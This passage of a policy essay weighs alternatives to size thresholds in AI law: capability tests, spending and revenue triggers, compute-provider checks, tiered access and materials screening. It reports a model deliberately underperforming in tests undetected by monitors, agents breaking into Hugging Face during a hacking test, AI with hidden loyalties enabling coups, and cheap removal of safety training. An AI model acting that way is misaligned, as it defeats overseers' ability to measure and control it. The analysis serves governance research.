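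The Aum case gives less reason to fear a poor group, which would have the same problems and no laboratory. AI can tell people what to buy, but it cannot make a supplier sell it to them. Chan and colleagues describe companies that make DNA to order as a critical control point because a digital design is harmless until somebody turns it into a molecule. Five people who want to fight a state with autonomous weapons would likewise have to obtain the weapons first.

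Robots could eventually do more of the bench work. AI systems have already directed laboratory machines through a few routine procedures. Equipment would then replace practical skill, so capability would depend less on staff and more on money.

Aum's size also made it easy to notice. On New Year's Day 1995, almost three months before the subway attack, a national newspaper reported that investigators had found traces linked to nerve gas near one of its compounds. The authorities had the kind of evidence that size thresholds depend on, but were too slow to act on it.

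### What agents cost, and who can see them

Running agents costs money, even though they earn no wages. The agents in the Fermat project wrote about six billion tokens. At an assumed price of $25 per million, that would cost $150,000, plus the cost of the text they had to read. METR used roughly $400,000 worth of free credits to investigate the 1,200 agents. The investigators had to use AI for much of the analysis because there was far more material than three people could read.

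Such sums would stop many small groups from running hundreds of agents for weeks, but they are far smaller than the payroll they might replace. A proof that specialists had expected to take years cost $150,000, about a year's pay for one experienced American programmer. Smaller jobs cost much less. Anthropic's researchers produced a formal proof of a lesser theorem about prime numbers in three days, using three personal subscriptions of a kind anyone can buy.

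Criminals may not pay for the AI they use. In one of the cases from 2026, Anthropic found that attackers had stolen a victim's access to an AI service and used it against other targets for about three weeks. The victim paid for the attackers' agents, so no threshold based on the attackers' own spending would have detected this use.

Secrecy is the one capability that small groups have always had. Everyone who joins a plot can confess, boast or inform on the others, and a large organisation has to spend money on preventing this. If AI agents replace accomplices, fewer people know about the plot. There are also fewer salaries, phone calls and journeys, the traces that made organisation a convenient proxy for capability.

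Using a company's model creates a different kind of evidence, because the company can monitor what its customers ask for. Anthropic found the two students and the 832 accounts this way. A group that runs a downloaded model on its own machines avoids this monitoring, so its use of AI removes some of the old evidence without creating any to replace it.

### Fewer people inside large institutions

AI can also help a few people at the top of an organisation that is already large. *AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) starts from the fact that even dictators need soldiers to obey them, officials to carry out their policies, and workers to keep the economy going. Any of these people can refuse. In August 1991 an attempted coup in Moscow collapsed partly because elite troops would not storm the Russian parliament.

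Davidson and colleagues argue that AI systems better than human experts at strategy, weapons design and hacking could remove this check. A head of state might replace soldiers and officials with AI that obeys only one person. People who build AI could give it a hidden loyalty to themselves that security tests would miss and that would emerge only after an army had deployed the system. Or a few senior officials could keep the most capable systems to themselves and use them to gain power until they could seize the rest. Strikes and civil disobedience would achieve little against a government that no longer needed the people taking part.

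This argument is about future systems, and no such coup has happened. Armies have good reasons not to hand their weapons to machines that answer to one person, and Davidson and colleagues expect some caution, though they fear that competition between countries will erode it. Rivals inside the same state would also have AI, and the remedies Davidson and colleagues propose depend partly on that. They want several institutions to share access to the best systems, governments to buy from more than one supplier, and auditors to look for hidden loyalties. Whether the danger is real therefore depends on who has access, which a law can influence.

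The Next Web reports that a single consultant in Bamako used Claude in place of an engineering team to build a surveillance system for Mali's intelligence service. The system monitored about 25 million SIM cards. A team would have included several people who might have objected, resigned or talked to a journalist.

Size thresholds are badly suited to detecting when power is concentrated in a few people inside an organisation. An institution that replaced most of its staff with AI agents would look smaller by headcount just as its leaders became more powerful. Its budget would still show that it was large, but not that three people could now do what had once required the cooperation of thousands. To detect that, a law would need a test of who controls the organisation's systems.

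### Headcount and wealth

AI has weakened headcount as a sign of capability far more than wealth, and it has done so unevenly.

| Function | Can AI replace it? | What headcount still indicates | What wealth still indicates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expertise | Often at a computer, partly at a bench | Little for cyberattacks, something for laboratory work | Little, because good models are cheap to use |
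| Labour | Yes, for digital work that is easy to check | Ability to do physical work on a large scale | Ability to run many agents for a long time |
| Coordination | Increasingly, with suitable software | Less and less | Very little |
| Money | No, but it makes many tasks cheaper | Never much | A great deal, though small sums now go further |
| Materials | No | Some ability to obtain and handle them | Ability to buy them where suppliers allow it |
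| Secrecy | It reduces the number of people who must keep quiet | If anything, a higher risk of discovery | Little, apart from the traces that large purchases leave |

For cyberattacks, a minimum headcount is now almost useless as a measure of danger. A minimum level of wealth is not much better, unless lawmakers are worried only about state-scale campaigns. In biology, the need for laboratories and materials still favours organisations with some money. But the evidence that the need for practical skill will hold back small groups is weaker than it looked at the start of 2026, and it comes from models that are already out of date.

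Wealth is still a good sign of who can train a frontier model, even though training compute has weaknesses as a measure of danger. But wealth is a poor sign of who can misuse a model, so a lawmaker who only replaces a headcount test with a revenue test will improve the rules for AI developers but do very little about misuse by their customers.

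## Replacing size with a direct test of capability

If the danger depends more on the model than on the wealth of whoever uses it, a law could base its threshold on what the model can do. Such a capability threshold specifies an ability in advance, and duties apply once tests show that a model has it.

Companies have written most of the existing capability thresholds. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* describes company safety frameworks as a foundation for California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the EU AI Act. SB 53 lets each large developer choose the thresholds in its own framework.

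### From a feared outcome to a duty

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* has two levels of dangerous capability, High and Critical. In September 2026 the company announced that a new model, Astra, had reached the Critical level for cyberattacks, which no earlier OpenAI model had done.

| Step | OpenAI's Critical threshold for cyberattacks |
|---|---|
| Name the harm | Thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage |
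| Define the ability | Finding and exploiting unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems without human help, or inventing and carrying out new kinds of attack on such targets when given only a general goal |
| Choose the tests | Automated tests, and trials led by experts |
| Decide what counts as crossing | The company judges the evidence as a whole, since the definition contains no score |
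| Attach duties | Adequate safeguards during development as well as before release |

OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that Astra got a perfect score on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can write attacks on known software flaws. The model might have come across those flaws in its training data, so OpenAI built a new test from 20 serious flaws that had become public more recently. Astra did much better on it than the company's previous model, and also found and used two previously unknown flaws during the test. In the expert-led trials, it built an attack that ran commands on a computer when the browser opened a file, and another that gave an ordinary user full control of an operating system.

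Astra's exploitation of unknown flaws is much better evidence than an exam score, because that is the ability the threshold describes. But the definition refers to "many" hardened systems, and the published trials cover one browser and one operating system, so somebody had to decide that these were a fair sample.

OpenAI announced on 7 August, in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), that it could not rule out the Critical level and, as a precaution, was pausing any work on Astra that did not yet meet stricter security rules.

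According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), the company stopped one kind of training on its latest models for two weeks and kept its largest planned run on hold for longer. It also estimated that monitoring takes roughly 20% as much computation as the work it covers. OpenAI was responding partly to the threshold and partly to an incident in which its agents had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. It released Astra on 3 September, but at first gave only a small group of testers access to the model's most advanced hacking abilities.

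A threshold that AI meets only by working without human help can be too high, because AI might greatly help human hackers before it automates their work, an objection raised in the online critique *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*. This is a serious problem for a law concerned with small groups, since two students with a very good AI assistant may be as dangerous as a model that works alone.

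### The user behind the threshold

In its *Frontier Safety Framework*, Google DeepMind identifies the main ways a model could lead to severe harm, then defines a "Critical Capability Level" as the minimal set of abilities the model would need to do so. This makes the reasoning easier to check, but the minimal set depends on who is using the model. A group that includes a virologist needs less help from the model than five accountants, so a threshold written with the accountants in mind may be too high for the virologist's group.

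Anthropic's thresholds describe the user more explicitly. In March 2025 the company added a threshold for models that could substantially help "moderately resourced state programs" develop chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Its policy already had a lower threshold for models that would significantly help people with basic technical training. These thresholds still assume an organisational size, but for the user instead of the developer. A lawmaker worried about small groups can choose the lower one.

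The frameworks also differ in what happens after a model crosses a threshold. Early versions of Anthropic's policy committed the company to pause if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before a model reached the next level. The July version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) makes regular risk reports central, with rules for outside review. A report can cover dangers that nobody foresaw when writing the thresholds, but a regulator would find a promise to pause easier to enforce than an argument that risk is low.

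METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* compares the policies of 12 companies. Eight contain conditions for halting development, and only seven deal with drawing out a model's full abilities during tests.

### How much risk is too much

A capability threshold leaves out how likely the harm is. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) contrasts it with a risk threshold, which limits the likelihood and severity of harm directly. American aviation rules, for example, allow at most a one-in-a-billion chance per flight-hour of a failure that would prevent a safe flight and landing. In the British nuclear industry, a plant's yearly risk of killing a member of the public is unacceptable above one in 10,000 and broadly acceptable below one in a million.

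A regulator can use a risk threshold to set a capability threshold. It decides how much risk of a particular harm is tolerable, traces the ways a model could contribute to that harm, and estimates the level of capability at which the risk would become too high.

Suppose a government will tolerate one extra biological attack per century because of a model, or 0.01 a year, and expects 20 groups a year to try to use the model in an attack. The model may then raise each group's chance of success by at most 0.01 ÷ 20, or one in 2,000. If safeguards block 18 of those groups, the limit for the other two rises to one in 200. The same model might therefore be acceptable with good safeguards but not as a free download, because users could remove the safeguards.

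Nobody could apply this calculation with confidence today, because the number of groups is a guess and the laboratory trials with novices were too small to measure a model's effect precisely. Koessler and colleagues accept that estimates of AI risk are still highly unreliable. They recommend that companies use risk thresholds to help set capability thresholds, then base decisions mainly on the capability thresholds.

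Koessler and colleagues warn that a company that has to keep its estimated risk below a threshold will be tempted to produce a low estimate. Still, setting the threshold in advance makes it harder for the company to decide that the risk was acceptable all along once it has an expensive model ready to sell. They think regulators are ultimately the most legitimate people to set the threshold, which seems right, since the public bears most of the risk.

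### Comparing a model with its rivals

Capability and risk thresholds are absolute, but other definitions are relative and count a model as frontier if it is close to the best available. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) uses a relative definition to propose which developers outsiders should audit, and compares it with one from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body. The EU AI Act also has a relative definition.

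| Source | A model counts if |
|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 3(64), on "high-impact capabilities" | Its capabilities match or exceed those of the most advanced general-purpose models |
| Frontier Model Forum | It outperforms every other model that has been widely deployed for at least 12 months, on ordinary benchmarks or on tests of high-risk abilities |
| Brundage and colleagues | It is no more than a year behind the best on a broad set of general tests |

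Suppose the best model a year ago scored 40 on a set of tests, and today's best scores 65. A new model that scores 45 beats last year's best, so it counts as frontier under the definition used by Brundage and colleagues. It also counts under the Forum's definition if last year's best was already in wide use. The EU definition, read literally, would exclude it because it scores far below today's best.

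The EU's compute presumption partly makes up for this, but developers can try to rebut it. As the most advanced models improve, a developer whose model only just exceeds 10²⁵ FLOP will have a better argument that its model doesn't match them.

A relative definition does not go out of date as a fixed number does, but it is less predictable, because whether a model counts depends on what competitors release. Brundage and colleagues note that a slowdown in progress would leave very few systems within their definition, while rapid progress would bring in many. Their definition can also miss a specialised model that does badly on general tests but is dangerous in one field. They suggest adding separate thresholds for particular dangers.

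The definition can also miss an old model that is still dangerous. If the model that scores 65 today can help someone attack a power grid, it will still be able to do so in 2029, when it may be too far behind the best models to count as frontier. The danger may be smaller by then if defenders have fixed the flaws it could exploit. That is much less likely with biological weapons, because human vulnerability to a virus can't be patched like a software flaw.

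A relative definition therefore seems better for deciding which models to study, since the newest ones are the least understood. Safeguards should depend on an absolute threshold, so that they still apply to a dangerous model after a better one comes out.

### A reason not to look

*Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) makes a strong objection to using dangerous capabilities to decide which developers a law covers. If a developer comes under the law only when it finds something dangerous, it has a reason not to look for dangers or disclose any it finds. This would be especially harmful because the public depends on the large developers for much of what it knows about these dangers. Ball and Ramakrishnan would prefer a trigger based on the company, such as its spending on AI research.

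The objection is much weaker if a separate criterion, such as training compute, determines who has to test, because the results then determine only what the developer must do next. But a developer that expects a bad result to delay its product still has a reason to test half-heartedly.

OpenAI's decision in August suggests a remedy, which is to require developers to take precautions until they can rule out a dangerous ability. A weak test would then not exempt them. Applied to every developer, the rule would cover many whose models aren't dangerous, because it is hard to prove that a model can't do something. It makes more sense for the few developers above a compute threshold, preferably with outsiders checking their work.

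### Late tests and weak tests

Ball and Ramakrishnan also point out that dangerous abilities are likely to emerge during training, when they are hardest to assess, and may remain unclear even after training ends. A test of the finished model comes too late to protect it from theft during training. Developers can test unfinished versions, and OpenAI warned about Astra almost four weeks before its release. But rules on security during training have to depend on something known earlier, such as planned compute.

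Testing can cause harm too. The agents that broke into Hugging Face were taking a test of their hacking ability at the time.

The results also depend on the tester's effort and tools. A model may do better with more time, better software around it or some further training. OpenAI's published results for Astra came from a version with special access for advanced security work, not the one most customers use. That was sensible, because a thief who stole the weights would not be limited to the ordinary version.

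A model might even hide what it can do. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that Astra could deliberately underperform in tests without the company's monitors noticing. OpenAI pushed the model to evade monitoring in these trials, so the finding doesn't show that Astra would underperform of its own accord.

Success in a test is therefore better evidence that a model has a capability than failure is that it lacks one. Astra found unknown flaws, so it can certainly do so, but a model that found none might have succeeded with another week. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (Raman, Madkour and colleagues, 2025) recommends setting thresholds with a margin of safety to allow for this uncertainty. Google DeepMind (2025) already applies some safeguards before a model reaches a critical level.

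Testing is also harder for small developers. Finding out whether a model can help make a weapon takes specialists and sometimes secret information, which a start-up of four is unlikely to have. Brundage and colleagues warn that start-ups unable to undergo even a basic audit might give up on launching products. A government could test these models itself, or ask for a short screening test and require more only if the results are worrying, but both options need skilled testers.

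### Who can do the testing

Brundage and colleagues estimated in January 2026 that specialised non-profits and government institutes had only a few hundred full-time staff working on frontier AI safety. The UK's AI Security Institute reported more than 100 technical staff and £66 million in annual funding. METR, one of the best-known independent evaluators, had between 21 and 50 employees.

Developers mostly take part in outside testing voluntarily and have a lot of influence over its terms. Evaluators who want access to the next model may feel pressure to soften their criticism of the current one. Even so, British and American government testers have found safety problems before release that developers then fixed.

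At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies promised to define thresholds at which severe risks would be intolerable without adequate safeguards. Twenty-seven countries and the EU said they would also work on such thresholds, but the main European and American laws still leave the details largely to the companies. The EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI goes further by requiring companies that sign it to have qualified, independent outsiders evaluate their riskiest models, if they can find any. As of January 2026, Meta and Chinese developers were among those that had not signed.

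Access has improved since then. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part in a pilot assessment of the risks from AI agents inside the companies, described in METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*. In October, Anthropic began giving six METR staff nearly the same access to internal systems as its own risk team, according to a Japanese news report, *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限* (春夏冬, 2026). If five leading laboratories each needed six people, METR would have to assign 30, more than half its staff even on the highest estimate from January.

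### How reliable the tests have proved

METR's reviews of Anthropic show how much experts can conclude from this evidence. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) examined the company's claim that its models posed a low risk of catastrophe in July 2026. Their *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* covered misalignment, in which a model pursues goals its developer did not intend. Their best guess was that the claim was right, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, not because of safeguards or training. They were not confident that Anthropic's methods would have detected a higher risk.

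Their conclusion therefore depends heavily on what the models could not do, which is what tests are worst at establishing. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) concedes that its models might have stronger hidden abilities, and might recognise tests more often, than the company believes. The review was also fairly light, as it was based only on Anthropic's internal report. The company could have vetoed the review but did not, and it removed nothing.

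METR had much better access for its next review, which covered the risk of AI speeding up AI research. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. Anthropic had also changed its threshold for automated AI research since its previous risk report, which makes it harder for outsiders to follow the company's progress towards a fixed threshold.

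Outsiders cannot easily check METR's judgement either. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR found most informative, to avoid helping other developers. Much of that evidence had several plausible interpretations, and researchers at both organisations were very uncertain about how to combine it. A regulator with less access would probably find it even harder to interpret.

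The Astra case was clearer because a single trial can show whether an attack takes over a computer. Nobody can demonstrate the acceleration of research that way. Lawmakers who want to use capability thresholds should start with abilities that a model can demonstrate and others can check. For dangerous abilities in biology, where a full demonstration would be illegal or reckless, they will have to rely on partial tests and allow a wider margin.

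### Five people and a downloaded model

Five people could download an openly released model that its developer trained with 4 × 10²⁵ FLOP and tested without finding anything dangerous. They could then spend $50,000 on rented chips to train it further on software attacks, and connect it to hacking tools. At $2 per chip-hour, that money buys 25,000 hours on H100s, or about 3.5 × 10²² FLOP at 40% of peak speed, which is less than a thousandth of what the developer used.

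| Criterion | Are the five covered? |
|---|---|
| California's compute threshold | No, because the total is still below 10²⁶ FLOP |
| EU compute rules | Probably not, because Commission guidelines generally treat people who adapt a model as its provider only if they use more than a third of the original compute |
| Within a year of the best on general tests | Not if the model is still more than a year behind |
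| Frontier Model Forum's definition | Yes, if the model now beats all the older widely deployed models on tests of high-risk abilities |
| Capability threshold | Yes, if the model can now do what the threshold describes |

A capability threshold produces the most sensible result here because it depends on what the five have made rather than on how much they spent or how many they are. It also fits the approach of Brundage and colleagues, who count people as developers if they significantly extend a model's abilities through further training or major new features such as tools.

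A capability threshold is useful only if somebody tests the adapted model. A group of five people may not know how, and a regulator has no reason to notice them. A legal duty to run a simple test might catch careless researchers, but criminals would ignore it.

It would be more effective to test the original model before its developer releases the weights, and to include the kind of adaptation that a small group could afford. OpenAI did something similar with its open model gpt-oss, studying how much additional training could increase certain dangerous abilities and asking outside experts to criticise its risk assessment. If a law required such testing and a $50,000 adaptation pushed a model over the threshold, the developer would have to keep the weights private or find a safeguard that survives further training. A small group would then have nothing dangerous to download, and nobody would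 need to find the group.

The developer can test only the adaptation methods it knows about. If somebody discovers a better one a year later, the weights will already be on thousands of computers, and the developer will not be able to recall them.

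## Replacing size with spending, access or effects

Testing a model before release does nothing about dangerous weights that people have already downloaded, and few governments have enough skilled testers. Other proposals rely on things that are easier to observe: how much a developer spends, who rents computers or uses a model, what materials people order, and how many people get hurt.

### A billion dollars a year

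Ball and Ramakrishnan's proposal would cover any person or company that spent more than $1 billion on AI research and development in the previous calendar year, or plans to in the current one. Only work on general-purpose AI counts, so a bank that builds its own fraud detector would not be covered. They offer the wording as an illustration, and say that policymakers could choose a different amount or count only spending on computing.

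The rule would still be a size threshold, but it would measure spending instead of headcount or revenue. Ball and Ramakrishnan defend it by comparing banks with drugs. Many of an American bank's duties depend on its size, whereas the rules for a drug apply to that drug, whoever makes it. They think this makes sense because a failure inside a bank can quickly make a safe product risky, while a company's actions rarely make a pill more dangerous once it has left the factory. They think an AI developer is more like a bank, since it keeps changing its models and attackers keep looking for ways around the safeguards.

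The comparison works well for a model that a company runs on its own computers. A model with published weights is more like the pill, because the developer can no longer change it. Regulating the developer after publication also does little about the changes users can make to the model.

A law that regulates models one at a time could miss dangers that have little to do with any single model. A spy might steal a valuable training method, or a developer might hire a saboteur or quietly abolish the committee meant to prevent these problems. Two models might also be dangerous only in combination, for instance if a skilled agent lacks knowledge of pathogens and a weak model can supply it.

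A spending threshold also avoids some arguments about how to count computation. Ball and Ramakrishnan ask whether a law should count a training run that failed and had to restart, or the computation of a model that goes on learning after its release. But spending can also be counted in different ways. DeepSeek put the cost of V3's final training run at under $6 million, which left out earlier research and experiments. The FRONTIER Act, the U.S. House of Representatives bill with three tiers, deals with part of this problem by counting money a developer has paid or owes, even if its accounts spread the cost over several years.

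A company might try to stay below the threshold by dividing its spending among subsidiaries. American courts and regulators already have ways to disregard such divisions, and Ball and Ramakrishnan expect evasion to be obvious because so few companies are near the frontier.

### Spending, revenue or both

A spending test is most useful for a well-funded laboratory that sells nothing. The FRONTIER Act's sponsors moved partly towards such a test. According to Cybersecurity Dive, their June draft defined large developers as those with more than $500 million in annual revenue, while the July bill requires both revenue and spending. In its June framework, Anthropic (2026) proposed covering developers that train models with more than 10²⁵ FLOP and either earn more than $500 million a year from AI or spend more than $1 billion a year on AI research and development.

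The choice between "and" and "or" matters a great deal. Suppose two developers have each trained a model with 2 × 10²⁶ FLOP, and their yearly figures have been the same for three years.

| Rule | No revenue, $1.2 billion a year in AI spending | $600 million a year in AI revenue, $300 million in AI spending |
|---|---|---|
| Ball and Ramakrishnan's trigger | Covered | Not covered |
| Anthropic's June 2026 framework | Covered | Covered |
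| California SB 53, large developers | Not covered | Covered |
| FRONTIER Act, large tier | Not covered | Not covered |

The FRONTIER Act's large tier leaves out a company that has no sales, and also one that has spent $900 million over three years instead of $1 billion. Anthropic's version, which covers a company that passes either the sales test or the spending test, seems better because any such company can afford to write safety reports.

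Investors in start-ups worry about a threshold set too low. *What Counts as an AI Startup?*, from the venture capital firm a16z, describes companies of seven people, mostly with doctorates, that spend much of their money on computing. A couple of PhD students can sometimes raise more than $100 million. The firm prefers a revenue test, because a company with substantial sales can hire lawyers, but it concedes that one small company reached annual sales of $500 million within about 15 months.

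The firm invests in these start-ups, so it has an obvious interest in sparing them. Its complaint is reasonable against a threshold of about $5 million, but much less so against one of $1 billion, because even a company of seven people can afford a lawyer if it has that much money. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) makes the opposing argument that compliance would cost only a small fraction of what a frontier developer spends anyway.

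A threshold of $1 billion can still miss a capable developer. At $2 per chip-hour, $900 million would pay for six training runs of 10²⁶ FLOP each. The leading models now take about ten times as much computation as one of those runs, so the threshold covers their developers, but a laboratory just behind them could fall below it.

Ball and Ramakrishnan admit that their approach may not be adequate if dangerous capabilities spread to models well behind the frontier. They think it would still be necessary, because the newest models would pose new dangers that somebody had to study, but they "do not have any very good answer" for the models behind the frontier. If only a few firms were building the dangerous models, a second spending threshold might cover those firms. Otherwise governments might have to restrict who can own or use a model. Ball and Ramakrishnan consider such restrictions a serious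 risk to personal liberty and doubt they would work without close international cooperation.

By comparison, a spending test places very little burden on individuals, because a regulator needs to see the accounts of a few large companies and needs no information about their customers.

### Checking who rents the computers

Banks have to verify their customers' identities to make money laundering harder. Egan and Heim (2023), in *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers*, proposed a similar duty for companies that rent out computing power on the scale needed for advanced AI.

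A provider would first find out who was behind the customer. Egan and Heim borrow an American financial definition of an owner: anyone who holds at least 25% of a company or has substantial control over it. The provider would also ask in general terms what the computing was for and, where relevant, who else would use it. It would then watch for warning signs, such as a customer that said it would run a finished model but whose usage looked like training.

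For the largest customers, this would take little extra work. *Governing Through the Cloud* (2024) lists what providers already collect, including names, billing addresses, card details and login times. Few customers can run frontier workloads, so a provider could examine each one carefully.

Governments have begun adopting parts of the idea. The US Commerce Department proposed identity checks for foreign cloud customers in early 2024, and since November 2026 sellers of advanced chips have had to consider whether a data centre will serve Chinese companies. Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, wants the US to make cloud providers screen customers who develop AI and report suspicious behaviour, according to The News International's *Microsoft urges US cloud providers to screen AI customers* (2026). Microsoft is one of the largest providers, and a legal duty would stop competitors from winning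 customers by asking fewer questions.

These checks are most useful against a company that hides behind a subsidiary to rent thousands of chips, and much less useful against the five people who adapt a downloaded model for $50,000, using about 3.5 × 10²² FLOP. A threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP would be nearly 300 times too high to cover them. A threshold of 10²² would cover them, but also everyone else who spent about $14,000 or more on training, including many university laboratories and start-ups.

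Lowering the threshold might not help much. Two students with no criminal record would probably pass an identity check, because it confirms who customers are but reveals little about what they intend. Others could avoid the check by using a stolen account or buying their own chips.

The loss of privacy grows as the threshold falls. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) proposes that cloud providers log all access and usage under each user's identity, let regulators inspect the records, and refuse to give unverified users more than a set amount of computing. Such logs could show a government which newspaper was analysing a leaked archive, or which opposition party was using AI to plan its campaign. That is a serious loss of privacy for a system that a small group could avoid by using its own machines. Detailed checks on a few very large customers seem much easier to justify.

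### Tiers of access to models

A law could instead control who uses the model. Toh and Jain (2026), in *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)*, propose three tiers:

| Tier | Intended for | Conditions |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Education and learning about AI | Anyone may use the model anonymously or download it |
| 2 | Research, development and experiments | Registration, identity checks and usage records, which become stricter as capability rises |
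| 3 | The most capable or consequential systems | Only vetted users, with full records, and no public download |

A system's tier depends on its capability, how independently it acts, how serious its mistakes could be, and its purpose and safety record. Toh and Jain assign a tier on each of these four measures, then apply the highest:

T = max(capability, autonomy, consequences, use and safety)

Suppose a model that orders supplies for hospitals is in Tier 2 for capability but Tier 3 for autonomy, because it works for days with authority to spend money. The whole system then goes in Tier 3. Taking the highest score prevents a developer from offsetting a serious danger with good results elsewhere, but it could also put a lot of ordinary software in the higher tiers. Many agents that write code for businesses now work for long periods with little supervision, and few of them need the same controls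 as a system that can design pathogens.

Controlling access by keeping the weights lets a developer monitor users, fix a fault or cut somebody off. Nobody can do any of this with a downloaded copy, and its safeguards may be cheap to remove. Toh and Jain cite an experiment in which researchers removed the safety training from one of Meta's Llama 2 models for less than $200.

Tiered access works best when a new capability exists in only one or two models and their developers have kept the weights private. OpenAI used a simple form of it when it gave only a small group access to Astra's most advanced hacking abilities. Tiered access fails once a comparable model is available for download, and Toh and Jain accept that some weights will leak and that some developers will publish theirs. They expect tiers to make such leaks and releases rarer and more expensive.

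Someone also has to decide who gets access. Toh and Jain would prefer an independent body, such as a national AI safety institute, to certify each system's tier. In August the advocacy group ARI (2026) complained that the Trump administration was regularly preventing the release of frontier models on "unspecified criteria". If ARI is right, published criteria would improve on current American practice.

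Vetting can make access depend on size again. Toh and Jain want researchers and auditors to have access to Tier 3 alongside large institutions, but a bank has a legal department to complete its application, while a researcher working alone does not. A dissident may have good reasons not to give a name. Toh and Jain concede that their plan would concentrate capability in fewer hands. Sharing access among several institutions, as Davidson and colleagues recommend, would reduce that danger. Rejected applicants should also be able to appeal.

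### Counting agents instead of people

If one person can do a department's work with 50 agents, a law might count agents the way older laws counted staff. Toh and Jain come fairly close to this idea, since the top level of their autonomy scale includes systems that can start other agents by themselves, but they don't set a number of agents. Ball and Ramakrishnan ask whether hundreds of small models working together are less dangerous than one large one, but they use the question to argue for regulating companies. Neither SB 53 nor the FRONTIER Act counts agents.

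The number of agents is a poor basis for a legal threshold. A hundred agents working for one day may do about as much as one agent working for a hundred days, if the parts of the job don't depend on one another. An agent can also hand small tasks to other agents that exist for only a few seconds. A limit of 50 agents would mostly encourage people to stay below it by giving each agent more work.

Counting the text that agents process would be better. The agents that wrote the Fermat proof produced roughly 550 million tokens a day. Companies that sell access to models already count tokens to bill their customers, so they could easily look more closely at an account whose use suddenly increased.

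But heavy token use suggests only that a lot of work was done, and most work is harmless. The Fermat project would have triggered almost any alarm based on token counts, while a skilled criminal who needed help with only one step might never trigger one. Outsiders also can't count the tokens used on a private machine.

Running even a thousand agents would not make a lone attacker a party to an armed conflict. Token counts seem useful as a reason for a company to check an account, but not as a legal definition of who is dangerous. Reading what the agents wrote reveals far more about a person than the token count does, so a company should need more than a high count before reading it.

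### Limits on materials

Some attacks need physical materials, which a law can control regardless of who buys them. The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, bans chemical weapons in any quantity and requires member states to apply the ban to everyone under their jurisdiction. It also sets quantity thresholds for chemicals with peaceful uses. A country may hold at most one tonne of the most dangerous group, which includes sarin, and only for purposes such as research, medicine and protection. A government must also declare any plant that makes more than 30 tonnes a year of certain common industrial chemicals that could be used in weapons.

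Such limits are useful because inspectors can check quantities without having to prove intent. They work well against a state that wants to build an arsenal, but Aum Shinrikyo needed only a few litres of impure sarin to attack the Tokyo subway. A limit of 30 tonnes is also a size threshold, because it applies to industrial-scale production and a small group falls far below it. The general ban still covers that group, but the police need another way to find it.

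Limits designed for individuals can be much lower. In Britain, members of the public need a licence to buy certain chemicals used in home-made explosives, and shops must report suspicious purchases. These rules make bombs harder to build, although Emad Al Swealmeen still built one in his flat.

Biology has a similar control point in the companies that make DNA to order. Anthropic proposes that the law require these companies, and manufacturers of laboratory DNA synthesisers, to check requested sequences for known or predicted hazards. They would also have to verify any customer who requested a worrying sequence. Most customers would not need to be verified, because the companies would screen the order first.

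Screening could greatly limit what a small group gains from AI. In the earlier example, AI raised the group's chance of success to about 8%, with materials as the main obstacle. If screening cuts the group's chance of obtaining them from 10% to 1%, its overall chance falls to 0.8%, and better AI advice could not raise it above 1%.

Screening protects people only if nearly every supplier takes part, because a buyer needs to find only one that doesn't. It also gives suppliers a reason to examine confidential designs, so the law should limit what they keep and whom they tell. Cyberattacks involve no comparable purchase to screen, because the attacker needs only a computer and an internet connection. Drone parts are nearly as hard to screen because they have so many ordinary uses.

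### Figures for harm

Some laws define the harm they cover. California's SB 53 concerns incidents that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage. CSIS found that American bills on frontier AI generally use thresholds of 50 to 100 deaths and $1 billion in damage, while the EU also considers disrupted infrastructure, violations of rights and environmental harm.

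A threshold based on the amount of harm describes what lawmakers want to prevent, and it doesn't go out of date when chips get cheaper. According to *Congress Moves at Tech Pace*, all the FRONTIER Act's strongest powers depend on such a threshold. It is most useful in an emergency, when officials have good evidence that a particular model could cause a disaster.

These laws mostly deal with harm that has not happened yet, so someone has to make an uncertain forecast of it. Duties that begin only after an injury can come too late. California requires a developer to report stolen weights only if the theft leads to death or bodily injury. The FRONTIER Act would require a report even if nobody had been hurt, which is better because the government might still be able to warn people before anyone used the stolen model.

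The figures can also exclude harm from many small incidents. If criminals used a model to steal $4 million from each of 300 hospitals, the total would be $1.2 billion. But both SB 53 and the FRONTIER Act refer to a single incident, so lawyers could argue that the thefts were separate incidents, each far below the threshold.

Liability for harm would do little to deter a small group. A large company has assets to lose, but five people can't pay $1 billion in damages, and may not expect to be alive or free when the damages are due. An armed-conflict test based only on intensity has a similar problem, because it measures the violence without identifying anyone who can be held responsible for it.

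A power to act on predicted harm can also threaten people who have done nothing wrong, because officials may shut down a useful model over a mistaken forecast. The FRONTIER Act includes some protections against this, according to Rep. Trahan's office. A provisional order would expire after 45 days and a final one after 90 unless the government made a fresh finding. The developer could also demand a hearing at which the government would have to justify the order.

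### Rules for particular uses

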